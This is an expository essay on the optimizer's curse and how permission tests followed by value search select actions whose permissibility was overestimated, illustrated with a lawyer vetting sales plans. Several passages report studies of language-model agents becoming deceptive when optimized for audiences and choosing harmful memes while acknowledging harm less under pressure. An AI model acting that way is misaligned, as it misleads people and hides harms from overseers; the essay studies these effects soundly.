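# The Optimizer's Curse and Estimates of Which Actions Are Permitted

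## The optimizer's curse, and what it means to estimate permissibility

A company that sells kitchen appliances wants more income from its existing customers. Its marketing staff draft thirty plans, including automatic renewals, paid warranties, and a "limited" discount that keeps being extended. A lawyer judges how comfortably each plan sits within consumer law. The company discards the plans the lawyer thinks are illegal and runs the most profitable of the rest. The lawyer is good at the job and is too strict about as often as too lenient. Even so, the plan the company runs will tend to be closer to the legal line than the lawyer judged, and will sometimes be over it.

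This is related to a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. When someone ranks options by imperfect estimates and takes the top one, the estimate for that option is on average too high, even if the estimates for all the options are right on average. Most writing on the curse concerns estimates of value, such as profit, lives saved or oil in the ground. If an agent must also estimate which actions are permitted, selection can favour errors in those estimates too. The value case is simpler and has a short proof.

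### The theorem

The name and the theorem come from Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper in the field of decision analysis. A decision maker faces $n$ options with true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$. "True value" here means the expected value that an analysis would arrive at with unlimited time, money and computing power. The analysis that the decision maker can afford yields estimates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ instead. These estimates are unbiased in the following sense: hold the true values fixed, repeat the analysis many times, and each $V_i$ averages out at $\mu_i$. The decision maker takes the option with the largest estimate, $i^*$. Then

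$$E[V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}] \ge 0,$$

so the expected disappointment is never negative.

To prove it, let $j$ be the option that is truly best. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so $V_{i^*} \ge V_j$. Option $j$ has the highest true value, so $\mu_{i^*} \le \mu_j$. Putting the two together,

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j .$$

Which option is $j$ does not depend on the estimates, so $V_j$ is an unbiased estimate and the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that walks through the same argument, adds that the left-hand side's average is positive unless the estimates always rank the best option first.

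The proof also shows that the disappointment arises because the decision maker uses the same estimates to choose an option and to forecast its value. A lucky error makes an option more likely to be $i^*$, and the forecast for $i^*$ then includes that error. If the decision maker instead has two independent sets of unbiased estimates, and chooses with the first and forecasts with the second, the expected disappointment is zero, as the same post shows. In the appliance company's case, this would mean having a second lawyer review the chosen plan from scratch, with mistakes independent of the first lawyer's. If both lawyers had learned the same doctrine from the same textbooks, their mistakes would not be fully independent.

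Smith and Winkler call the realized value of the chosen option minus its estimate "post-decision surprise", a term they took from Harrison and March (1984). A negative surprise is a disappointment, and the theorem means that the surprise is on average negative or zero. Thaler (1988) credits the better-known winner's curse to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. They argued in 1971 that the firm that wins an auction for a drilling lease tends to be the one that most overestimated the oil. The optimizer's curse differs in that one decision maker estimates many options, rather than many bidders estimating one prize.

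### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's first example shows that the expected disappointment can be well above the theorem's lower bound of zero. Three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation one. The largest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. Since the chosen option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, it is $0.85\sigma$.

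Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the general formula. If each estimate has distribution function $F$ and density $f$, the probability that all $n$ estimates fall below $v$ is $F(v)^n$. The density of the largest is therefore $nF(v)^{n-1}f(v)$, which puts more weight on high values than $f$ does. Its mean rises with $n$, but more and more slowly. With two equal options, the average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations. With four it is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. With thirty it is around 2, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook reprinted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Looking at more options is normally sensible, but it makes the winning estimate less trustworthy.

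Equal true values are the worst case, because then nothing except error decides the ranking. Smith and Winkler also spread the three true values out, to $-\Delta$, $0$ and $+\Delta$, and kept the errors at standard deviation one. The disappointment figures they first printed for this example were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse", traced the mistake to their simulation model and issued new ones:

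| Separation $\Delta$ | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a separation of one, less than half the correct figure. The old numbers still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes. At a separation of one, the decision maker picks the right option almost three times in four and still overestimates its value by half a standard deviation, so getting the ranking mostly right gives only weak protection against overestimation.

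Positive correlation between the errors reduces the average disappointment. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks a high one whenever there is one, so the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If the errors always agree, both estimates are high half the time and low half the time, and the average disappointment is zero, because a shared error favors neither option. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high and the decision maker always picks it, so the disappointment is the full fixed amount.

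All these examples give every option the same amount of noise. Letting the noise vary between options does more harm than adding options. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a charity evaluator that compares thirty programmes, with true effects spread by 100 lives and errors spread by 50. The top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, and the top-ranked programme was actually the best in slightly more than half of the runs. titotal then made half of the programmes "speculative", with the same spread of true effects but errors four times as wide. A speculative programme now ranked first in 93% of runs, usually when it wasn't the best. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as ranking all thirty together. The simulation is simplified and its numbers depend on the chosen spreads, but the mechanism is general. The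 options that an evaluator understands least are the most likely to get extremely high estimates. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before ranking them.

### Value, margin, test and selection

The appliance company has two numbers for each plan, the profit and the lawyer's estimate of how lawful the plan is. It uses the second number differently from the first, because it only needs a plan that is lawful enough, not the most lawful one.

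Some notation keeps the two apart. Each action $a$ has a value $u(a)$, which the agent wants to be as large as possible. It also has a permissibility margin $m(a)$, which measures how far the action lies inside what is permitted. A margin of zero or above means that the action is permitted, and a margin below zero means that it is not. The agent cannot observe $m(a)$. It has an estimated margin,

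$$\hat m(a) = m(a) + e(a),$$

where $e(a)$ is the error. The estimates are unbiased across all actions if the errors average zero over the whole set from which the agent chooses. A permission test is a rule that admits some actions to the choice and keeps out the others. The plainest one admits $a$ when $\hat m(a) \ge 0$. The selected action $a^*$ is then the most valuable action among those that pass:

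$$a^* = \arg\max \{\, u(a) : \hat m(a) \ge 0 \,\}.$$

For simplicity, take $u(a)$ as known. In practice the company estimates profit too, and suffers the ordinary optimizer's curse on that estimate as well.

In some problems the margin has natural units. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) considers a planner who wants the strategy with the best estimated outcome among those whose estimated mean cost is within a budget. The margin is the budget minus the true expected cost, in money. A factory under a noise limit has a margin in decibels. A lawyer's or an ethicist's margin is more of a score, and different reviewers might scale it differently, though they would all have to agree on where zero is.

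Other questions, such as whether someone made or broke a promise, have yes-or-no answers, with no margin to estimate. For these, the reviewer usually gives a probability. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Christian Tarsney discusses a rule that many philosophers have proposed for people who believe in moral constraints but are unsure whether an act would violate one. The rule forbids the act if the probability of a violation exceeds some threshold. This rule is also a permission test, and its threshold is the tolerated violation rate, $\varepsilon$, the highest probability of being impermissible that an action may have and still pass.

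### What a permissibility estimate can be about

A reviewer can be wrong about three kinds of things, and the most familiar is the facts. In one of Tarsney's cases, a man has tickets for a big game but vaguely remembers that he may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. He knows that breaking a promise is wrong, but he doesn't know whether he made one. The company's lawyer is also uncertain about a fact when she wonders how many customers will overlook a renewal notice.

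Tarsney then changes the story so that the man certainly texted Petunia that he would come, but did so from a hospital bed while on a strong painkiller. He now knows all the relevant facts, but he can still reasonably wonder whether a promise made in that state binds him, because he is unsure of the content of the rule. Lawyers often face this kind of doubt, such as when a statute requires a notice to be "clear" and a client wants to print it in pale grey type.

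A person can also be unsure which moral view is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes someone who thinks there is a 49% chance that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and who could slightly benefit a human being by doing those animals massive harm. Whether the act is permissible depends on which moral theory is right, and studying the animals more closely may not settle that. Several philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, hold that this kind of doubt has no bearing on what a person ought to do, which depends on the true moral principles whatever the person believes about them. Even on that view, the person's estimate of what is permissible may be wrong, and the error is if anything harder to excuse.

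The statistics are the same for all three. The proof above never used the fact that $\mu_i$ was an amount of money. It needed a fixed target, an estimate of that target, an error that averages zero, and a choice that depends on the error. One might object that there is no "true margin" for a moral question in the way that there is a true quantity of oil under a field. Smith and Winkler met a version of this complaint about value: an earlier writer, Tani, had objected to the word "true" because a value depends on the decision maker's state of information. They kept the word, and meant by it the answer that an analysis without limits would give. The same reading works for permissibility. The true margin is what a review with all the facts and unlimited reflection would find, and a reader who believes in moral facts can take it to be one of those. (Whether permission depends on the facts or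 on the agent's evidence is a further dispute, and the notation takes the facts.)

The three do differ in how their errors are correlated across plans. A mistake of fact tends to affect one plan. A mistaken reading of a rule affects every plan that falls under the rule, and a mistaken moral view may affect nearly all plans. The two-option example suggests that shared errors should weaken the curse, and on average they may. But that average is taken over many independent readings of the law or many moral views, and an agent typically has only one of each. If its reading or moral view is too lenient, many forbidden actions pass the test together.

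Smith and Winkler's theorem does not by itself cover $a^*$, whichever kind of doubt is involved. Their decision maker maximizes the estimate whose error is in question. An agent with a permission test maximizes $u$ and uses $\hat m$ only to sort actions into permitted and forbidden, so the claim that $e(a^*)$ averages above zero needs its own argument. The consequences of the error also differ. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a 2026 blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse on value makes a naive forecast of the result too optimistic but does not mean that the optimizer decides badly. A company that expected a million from its best plan and earned 800,000 may still have picked its best plan. But if its lawyer judges a plan to be just inside the law when it is just outside, the company breaks the law by carrying it out.

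## How a permission test followed by a search for value selects overestimated permissibility

The permission test does not depend on value, so it is easiest to work out its effect on the errors before adding the search for value.

### What the test does on its own

Suppose that the true margins follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The reviewer's errors are independent of the margins and also normal, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The estimated margins then have mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2 = \tau^2 + \sigma^2$. Among all the actions that share a particular estimate, the average error is

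$$E[e \mid \hat m] = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\,(\hat m - \mu).$$

When an estimate is above the average for all actions, some of the excess is on average error, and the noisier the reviewer, the larger the share. The test keeps only the actions with $\hat m \ge 0$. By the standard formula for a normal distribution with its lower part cut off, the estimates of those actions exceed $\mu$ by an average of

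$$E[\hat m - \mu \mid \hat m \ge 0] = s\,\frac{\varphi(\mu/s)}{\Phi(\mu/s)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Multiplying this by the share due to error gives the average overestimate among the admitted actions:

$$E[e \mid \hat m \ge 0] = \frac{\sigma^2}{s}\cdot\frac{\varphi(\mu/s)}{\Phi(\mu/s)}.$$

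Every term on the right is positive, so the actions that pass the permission test are on average less permissible than estimated. This is true even before any search for value, and even though the estimates are unbiased across all actions.

This example uses assumed numbers to illustrate the size of the overestimate. Like those in the later illustrations, they do not describe any real reviewer. Suppose the margins of the appliance company's plans are centered on the legal line ($\mu = 0$), and both the margins and the lawyer's errors have a standard deviation of one. The plans that pass then have an average estimated margin of 1.13, and half of that, 0.56, is overestimate. A quarter of the plans that pass are illegal.

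If we plot each plan with its true margin on the horizontal axis and the lawyer's error on the vertical axis, the points form a round cloud centered on zero, so every direction from the center is equally likely. The test admits plans whose margin and error add up to at least zero. Those plans cover 180 degrees of directions, and the true margin is negative in 45 of those degrees, so a quarter of the admitted plans are illegal. If the errors had half the standard deviation, the share would be 15%, and with double the standard deviation it would be 35%.

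The lawyer's strict mistakes do not offset the lenient mistakes, because the strict ones end up among the discarded plans. Those plans have an average error of −0.56, and a quarter of them were legal. The company never runs the legal ones, so it loses some profit and probably never finds out.

In *The Satisficer's Curse*, the economist Robert Marks (2013) names this effect and describes it as a systematic overvaluation that occurs whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. A satisficer takes an option that is good enough and does not look for the best one. Marks considers this curse more general than the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* notes that the effect also applies to budgets, where strategies that pass a cost test tend to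 be ones whose cost the planner underestimated.

The test is still useful. In the illustration, half of all the plans the lawyer reviews are illegal, compared with a quarter of those that pass. But a company that assumes every plan with an estimated margin of at least zero is legal will be wrong about that quarter.

### What the search for value adds

If a plan's profit is unrelated to its lawfulness and to the lawyer's mistakes, searching for the most profitable plan doesn't add to the overestimate or the risk of illegality. The most profitable admitted plan is then effectively a random draw from all the admitted plans. It still has a 25% chance of being illegal, and its margin is overestimated by 0.56 on average, whether the company drafted thirty plans or thirty thousand.

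Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula that fits this case, although his subject is language models that generate many answers and submit one that a verifier accepts. Let $a$ be the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and $b$ the probability that it is accepted at all. If the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, the probability that it submits a correct answer after $N$ tries is

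$$\frac{a}{b}\left(1-(1-b)^N\right).$$

The term in brackets is the probability that at least one candidate is accepted, and $a/b$ is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. More tries raise the bracketed term towards one but do not change $a/b$. In the company's case $a = 3/8$ and $b = 1/2$, so drafting more plans makes it more likely that one passes, but the plan the company picks is legal three times in four however many it drafts. Iyengar also considers systems that submit the accepted candidate with the highest score. Their accuracy depends on the share of candidates that are correct at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted candidates.

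An agent that searches for value also chooses by a score, so how often it goes wrong depends on the share of permitted actions among the most valuable candidates. Some profitable practices are bad for customers, which is partly why consumer law exists. Suppose, then, that more profitable plans tend to be less lawful, and that each extra standard deviation of profit lowers the margin by half a unit on average. The margins still vary around that average with a standard deviation of one, and the lawyer's errors also have a standard deviation of one. The table shows the result at four levels of profit.

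| Profit of the plans (illustration) | Mean true margin | Illegal before the test | Pass the test | Average overestimate among those that pass | Illegal among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | +1 | 16% | 76% | 0.29 | 7% |
| Average | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 25% |
| 2 above average | −1 | 84% | 24% | 0.92 | 55% |
| 4 above average | −2 | 98% | 8% | 1.32 | 82% |

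The lawyer is equally accurate in every row, and the estimates are unbiased before the test. But more profitable plans tend to have lower true margins, so they need a larger error in their favor to pass. Among plans with profit two standard deviations above average, those that pass have an average true margin of −0.08, so the typical approved plan is slightly illegal.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same dependence on the candidates when the candidates were computer programs. Language models of varying strength wrote solutions to programming problems, and the solutions that passed a standard set of tests were then run through a much more thorough set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. Although the tests were the same for every model, a single figure for how often passing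 solutions are right would have been misleading for most of them.

The 55% in the table is an average over all the plans that pass at that level of profit, including some with estimated margins well above zero. The plan that an optimizer picks may have an estimated margin of exactly zero. Suppose that the company can extend its "limited" discount by as many days as it likes, and that each extra day brings in more money and makes the discount harder to defend. The company will then extend it until the lawyer's estimated margin reaches zero. In a group of plans whose mean margin is −1, those with an estimate of exactly zero have true margins with mean −0.5 and variance 0.5, so 76% of them are illegal. Optimizers often end up on this estimated boundary. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 64% of cases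 on one simulated engineering problem and 70% on another.

A small average overestimate does not imply few violations. At the boundary the average overestimate is 0.5, compared with 0.92 for all admitted plans at that level of profit, but violations are more frequent because there is no room for even a small error.

### Are valuable actions usually less permissible?

The table assumed that they are. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) gives a general argument for this assumption. It considers an AI that searches for the business strategy with the highest estimated return, and it calls a strategy unethical if stakeholders might later punish it with fines, compensation claims or boycotts. If ethical and unethical strategies are equally good on average after these penalties, the unethical ones must look better to the AI beforehand, because its estimate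 leaves the penalties out. The penalties can be large. The paper cites a total of $276 billion for misconduct by Western banks.

The argument depends on the agent ignoring the penalties. An agent that accounted for them correctly would see no advantage in the unethical strategies under these assumptions. But a fine covers only some of the ways an action can be impermissible, and many wrongs go unpunished.

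There is some experimental evidence on both sides. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) studied language models optimized to compete for audiences' money, votes or attention. On all three of its tasks, small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation and harmful rhetoric. In those settings, the better-performing behavior was also less permissible.

*MemeEconomy* (2026) found the opposite correlation, with more ethical agents tending to earn more. Its language-model agents earned returns by picking memes in a simulated market that sometimes removed harmful ones. Across models and conditions, the rate at which agents avoided the most harmful content correlated at +0.37 with their return on investment. The most harmful option was always the worse bet, and the experimenters disclosed the risk of removal in the prompt. Many agents picked it anyway, and they did so more often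 when the experimenters framed the situation as a matter of survival.

This result shows that the relation between value and permissibility varies across settings, and that an agent's own rules and penalties can change it. A setting where an agent gains nothing from harmful actions may still be unsafe, because the agent selects on its estimate of value. The agents in this market apparently overestimated what harmful content would earn them. If an agent wrongly believes it would gain from forbidden actions, its search will favor them just as if the belief were true.

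Value can also be correlated with the reviewer's error. A lawyer may be more generous to plans that excite the sales director, or a plan may be very profitable because of a feature the lawyer overlooked. Suppose the most profitable plans are exactly as lawful as the rest, with a mean margin of zero, but the lawyer overestimates their margins by half a unit on average and underestimates those of other plans enough to be unbiased over the whole list. The share of illegal plans among the profitable ones that pass then rises from 25% to 32%.

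MemeEconomy contains a possible example. When the models judged 92 memes outside the market, they called 81 harmful. When choosing under pressure in the market, they acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same memes. Their judgment may have become more lenient once money was at stake, or they may have recognized the harm as before but not mentioned it, which would be a problem of candor and not a change in their estimates. Either way, a permission test based on what the models wrote in the market would have let through more harmful memes than one based on their separate judgments.

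### Longer lists of candidates

Suppose now that a test wrongly admits 5% of impermissible actions. This sounds fairly safe. But suppose also that $n$ impermissible actions are more valuable than the best permitted one that passes. If even one of those $n$ gets through, the agent will take it or another of them, because each beats everything permitted. With independent errors, the probability that at least one gets through is

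$$1 - 0.95^n.$$

The risk that the test wrongly admits at least one impermissible action is 40% with ten such actions, passes 50% at fourteen, and reaches 99.4% at a hundred. To keep the risk to 5% with a hundred, the test could wrongly admit only about one impermissible action in 2,000.

The relevant number is $n$, not the length of the whole list. An agent that considers a million actions has $n = 0$ if the best permitted action ranks above every forbidden one. Adding candidates does harm when they include forbidden actions near the top of the ranking, which is another reason the relation between value and permissibility matters.

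Beale and colleagues considered the case where unethical strategies have a slightly higher mean estimated return, a slightly wider spread of returns, or both. If returns follow a normal distribution, either advantage alone, however small, pushes the probability that the top strategy is unethical towards one as the number of strategies grows without limit. This holds even if only a small fraction of the strategies are unethical.

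The limit is lower when returns are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme results are much more common. For Pareto distributions, one fat-tailed family, the odds of picking an unethical strategy approach $(1+\gamma)^\nu$ times the odds under a random choice. Here $\gamma$ is the proportion by which the spread of unethical returns exceeds that of ethical ones, and $\nu$ is larger when the tail is thinner. At $\nu = 7$, a spread that is 5% wider multiplies the odds by 1.4, and one that is 50% wider by 17. A higher mean return does not affect the limit.

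Beale and colleagues' agent has no permission test. Adding one that wrongly admits 5% of unethical strategies, whatever their return, reduces the unethical fraction, but not to zero, and the limit for normal returns is the same for any fraction above zero. The test still helps a lot before the limit. If it also admits 95% of ethical strategies, it cuts the odds that a random admitted strategy is unethical by a factor of 19. In their numerical experiments with normal returns, the odds also climb quite slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of strategies. Such a test could therefore protect an agent with a modest list of options reasonably well, but it would fail under a sufficiently thorough search.

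#### When the errors are not independent

The formula $1 - 0.95^n$ overstates the risk if a reviewer's errors are correlated. Suppose a lawyer reads a statute correctly nine times in ten and then admits no illegal plans. One time in ten she misreads it and admits half of the illegal plans. Her average rate of wrong admissions is still 5%, but the probability that she admits at least one illegal plan is only about 10%, whether she reviews ten illegal plans or a hundred. When she does misread the statute, however, she admits about fifty of the hundred.

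Iyengar's data show that assuming independence can greatly overstate the chance of getting at least one correct answer in several tries. The language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten tries would succeed on 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems, so more tries on those rarely helped. Permission errors may well be similarly concentrated, with a few legal questions accounting for most of the mistakes.

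A company that worries about its lawyer might ask several lawyers to vote. This helps if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. He shows that a majority vote lowers the share of correct answers among those accepted whenever it multiplies the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of correct ones. The judges met that condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

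A long search can also be a sign that the solution it finds is wrong. Stroebl and colleagues simulated a programmer who draws solutions from a language model until one passes the tests. A correct solution earned one point, the penalty for a wrong solution that passed ranged from zero to eight points, and there was no penalty for drawing. When wrong solutions were penalized, the best limit on the number of draws was often below ten. For weak models with a high penalty, it was zero, so the programmer would have done better not to use the model. Problems that take many draws tend to be hard, and a passing solution to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

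The same arithmetic applies to permissions. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of impermissible plans and wrongly rejects 5% of permitted ones. If half the plans are permitted, 5% of those that pass are impermissible, but if only one in twenty is permitted, half of those that pass are impermissible. An agent that has had twenty attractive plans rejected and then sees one approved has some reason to suspect that it is in the second situation.

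### Poorly understood actions

So far the errors have had the same spread for every action. In practice, a lawyer who knows paid warranties well may never have seen a subscription whose price depends on how often the customer opens the fridge, so her error about the subscription is likely to have a wider spread. An action with true margin $m$ and an error with standard deviation $\sigma$ passes with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$. If two plans are equally illegal, both with a true margin of −1, a plan whose error has standard deviation 0.5 passes 2.3% of the time, while one whose error has standard deviation 2 passes 31% of the time, more than thirteen times as often.

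The lawyer also rejects more legal plans when they are unfamiliar. A plan with a margin of +1 passes 97.7% of the time at the lower noise level, which applies to familiar plans, and 69% at the higher one. More noise therefore brings the verdict closer to a coin toss rather than simply making the lawyer more lenient. If a company drafts as many legal plans at +1 as illegal ones at −1, 2.3% of the familiar plans that pass are illegal, compared with 31% of the unfamiliar ones.

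Under the curse on value, titotal's speculative charity programmes won because their estimates were extremely high. An impermissible action needs only an estimated margin above zero to pass, and gains nothing from a higher one. If the reviewer's error is normal and unbiased, such an action passes less than half the time, however noisy the reviewer is. This limit gives some protection against a single unfamiliar plan. But with ten unfamiliar plans at a margin of −1, the probability that at least one passes is 97.5%, compared with 21% for ten familiar ones, again assuming independent errors.

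Whether the selected action tends to be poorly understood depends on the candidates. If most of the valuable actions are comfortably permitted, noise mainly removes good options, and the well understood ones pass more often. If most of the valuable actions are impermissible, the ones that pass are mostly ones the reviewer understood badly. The second case seems likely for a company that has already adopted every familiar plan that is both legal and profitable, since any profitable familiar plan that remains is illegal.

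### Rankings survive errors that thresholds do not

One objection draws on Gelman's point that the optimizer's curse causes disappointment rather than bad choices. He was writing about value, but one might hope that the same is true of permissibility. The agent's chosen action would then be permissible by a slightly smaller margin than the agent expected, with no further harm.

The objection is largely correct for rankings. If an analyst overestimates every option by the same amount, the order and the choice stay the same. Iyengar proves a bound for his planner, which picks the configuration with the highest predicted success. The loss from picking the wrong configuration is at most the error for the one picked minus the error for the best one, so an error common to all of them cancels. Independent errors do not cancel, and they will sometimes put the wrong option first. But if they have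 the same spread for every option, and nothing else distinguishes the options in advance, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. If some estimates are noisier than others, it may not be, as with titotal's charities.

A permission test compares each estimate with a fixed threshold, so an error common to all the estimates does not cancel. Suppose that three plans have true margins of 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4 and would earn one, two and three million. The lawyer overestimates each margin by 0.5, so her estimates are 1.1, 0.3 and 0.1. She ranks the plans correctly by lawfulness, but all three pass, and the company runs the third, which is the most profitable but illegal. If the accountant had instead overestimated each profit by half a million and the lawyer had made no mistakes, the company would have run the first plan, the only lawful one.

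The contrast is clearest when an agent ranks plans by estimated margin. Suppose again that margins are centered on zero, with margins and errors both of standard deviation one, and that a very cautious company always runs the plan with the highest estimated margin, ignoring profit. With $n$ plans, the probability that its choice is illegal is exactly $1/(n+1)$, which falls from 9% with ten plans to 1% with a hundred. Its estimates still suffer badly from the optimizer's curse. With ten plans, it overestimates the chosen margin by 1.09 on average, almost twice the 0.56 for a company that picks at random from the plans that pass the permission test. Yet the second company breaks the law 25% of the time, compared with 9% for the cautious one.

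Almost nobody chooses this way, because the most lawful plan is probably not very useful. People use permission tests to find useful actions that are also permitted, so they require only that the estimated margin be at least zero. The curse then affects the choice. For the cautious company, overestimating a margin by 0.1 would only have made the chosen plan slightly less lawful than expected. With a permission test, the same error makes a plan with a true margin of −0.05 appear to have a margin of 0.05, so the lawyer approves it.

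Some violations happen even when an agent makes the best choice it could on its evidence, since any agent that acts under uncertainty will sometimes be unlucky. But this is a poor defense of the rule "admit anything with an estimated margin of at least zero", which ignores some of that evidence. In the case of the discount at the boundary, the company could have worked out from the spread of margins and errors that plans like this one are illegal 76% of the time. The plan passed because the company's test used only the estimated margin, which was zero.

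## Regressional and extremal Goodhart when the measure is a permissibility score

The appliance company cannot observe how lawful a plan is, so it relies on the lawyer's estimate. The problem with such substitutes is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined it with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's curse. An agent that searches hard for high values of an imperfect measure will tend to find cases where the measure is too high.

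Yudkowsky admitted that the exact conditions for the curse had "not yet been written out in a convincing way". Thomas and Kwa (2023) quote him in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and work out some of the conditions.

### A regulator with a threshold

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimization can break the relation between a measure and a goal. Its basic model is a permission test. A regulator cares about a goal $G(s)$ but can observe only a proxy $M(s)$, so it picks a threshold $c$ and declares a state $s$ permissible if $M(s) \ge c$. This is the test that the lawyer applies if $G$ is the true margin, $M$ is the estimated margin and $c$ is zero.

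Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's intervention changes how the system works, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with different goals exploits the measure. Marketing staff who word their plans to get past the lawyer would be an adversarial case. Regressional and extremal Goodhart can occur through selection alone, so they can affect a company that is simply looking for profit.

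In the regressional case, the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high $M$ also selects for noise. The lawyer's average overestimate of 0.56 for the plans that pass is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that any inexact metric has this problem, although *Embedded Agency*, an essay by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, suggests that Bayesian reasoning can overcome it.

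The regulator selects harder by raising $c$, while the company leaves $c$ at zero and looks for more profit. This difference affects how much of the later mathematics applies to the company.

### Two ways to be wrong about unfamiliar actions

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches states where the proxy relates to the goal differently than it does in ordinary states. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two forms.

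The first is model insufficiency, in which someone learns a relation that is roughly right in the region they have observed, and selection then moves outside that region. This typically happens when a simple formula, such as a straight line, fits well because the more complicated terms are small for ordinary cases. The true relation is the same everywhere, and a better model could in principle capture it.

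The second is a change of regime, where the relation itself differs between regions. In their examples, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, and the relation between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. A legal equivalent would be a statute that treats any "limited" discount longer than sixty days as misleading. A lawyer who has only seen shorter discounts could judge all of those correctly and still be wrong about a ninety-day one. More cases with shorter discounts would not help her, because the sixty-day rule does not apply to them.

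### A curved boundary

Here is an example of model insufficiency with made-up numbers. The company can use a sales technique at any intensity $x$, and profit rises with $x$. The true margin is

$$m(x) = 1 - 0.02x^2,$$

so the technique is legal up to $x = \sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1. The company has only ever used intensities from 0 to 5. The lawyer summarizes those cases with a straight line, $\hat m(x) = 1 - 0.1x$. Her error is

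$$e(x) = \hat m(x) - m(x) = 0.02x(x - 5).$$

This is zero at both ends of the ordinary range and negative in between, with a minimum of −0.125 at $x = 2.5$. So for everything the company has tried, the score is either exactly right or slightly too strict. If the ordinary cases are evenly spread, the correlation between the score and the true margin is 0.97.

Beyond $x = 5$ the error becomes positive and keeps growing. The company wants the largest $x$ with an estimated margin of at least zero, which is 10. The true margin there is −1, which is outside the law, compared with 1 for the mildest version of the technique.

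The line is too strict on average over the ordinary range, but an unbiased line does worse. The best-fitting line through evenly spread ordinary cases is about $1.083 - 0.1x$, and its errors average zero over that range. With that line, the company would choose $x = 10.8$, where the true margin is −1.35.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe selection that drives the proxy itself to extreme values. Under a permission test, the action becomes extreme, but its score need not be high. The action at $x = 10$ has an estimated margin of zero, lower than in any ordinary case, so an auditor who looked only for suspiciously high scores would miss it.

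#### Why a second opinion doesn't help

Nothing in this example is random. If a thousand lawyers learned from the same cases and drew the same line, the average of their estimates at $x = 10$ would still be zero.

When the noise is random, an independent review of the chosen plan corrects the error on average, but repeating the whole search does not. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, models researchers who try many unbiased analyses and report the largest result. In one example with 2,981 candidate analyses and a true value of zero, the reported result averages 0.35. Other researchers who repeat the search on new data will probably report a similar number, even though they will almost never pick the same analysis.

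Agreement between separate teams is therefore weak evidence that they are right, whether they used the same kind of search or set the same boundary between permitted and forbidden actions.

More reviews could help if the lawyer used them to fit a curve instead of averaging them, but the curvature is hard to detect between 0 and 5. If each review had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, she would need about 700 of them, evenly spread over that range, to expect an estimate of the curvature two standard errors from zero. A single review at $x = 10$, where the optimizer is heading, can be worth hundreds of reviews of ordinary cases. If the reviewer judged the plan on its own facts and ignored the line, the score would on average be two standard deviations below zero.

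#### An engine with negative emissions

Engineers have run into a similar problem. *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021) describes an optimizer that designed engines using a neural network trained on engine data. In an early version, the best design it found had negative emissions. Keeping each input within its range in the data was not enough. The solution still drifted to a region with no data, because individually ordinary settings can combine into an engine unlike any that has been measured.

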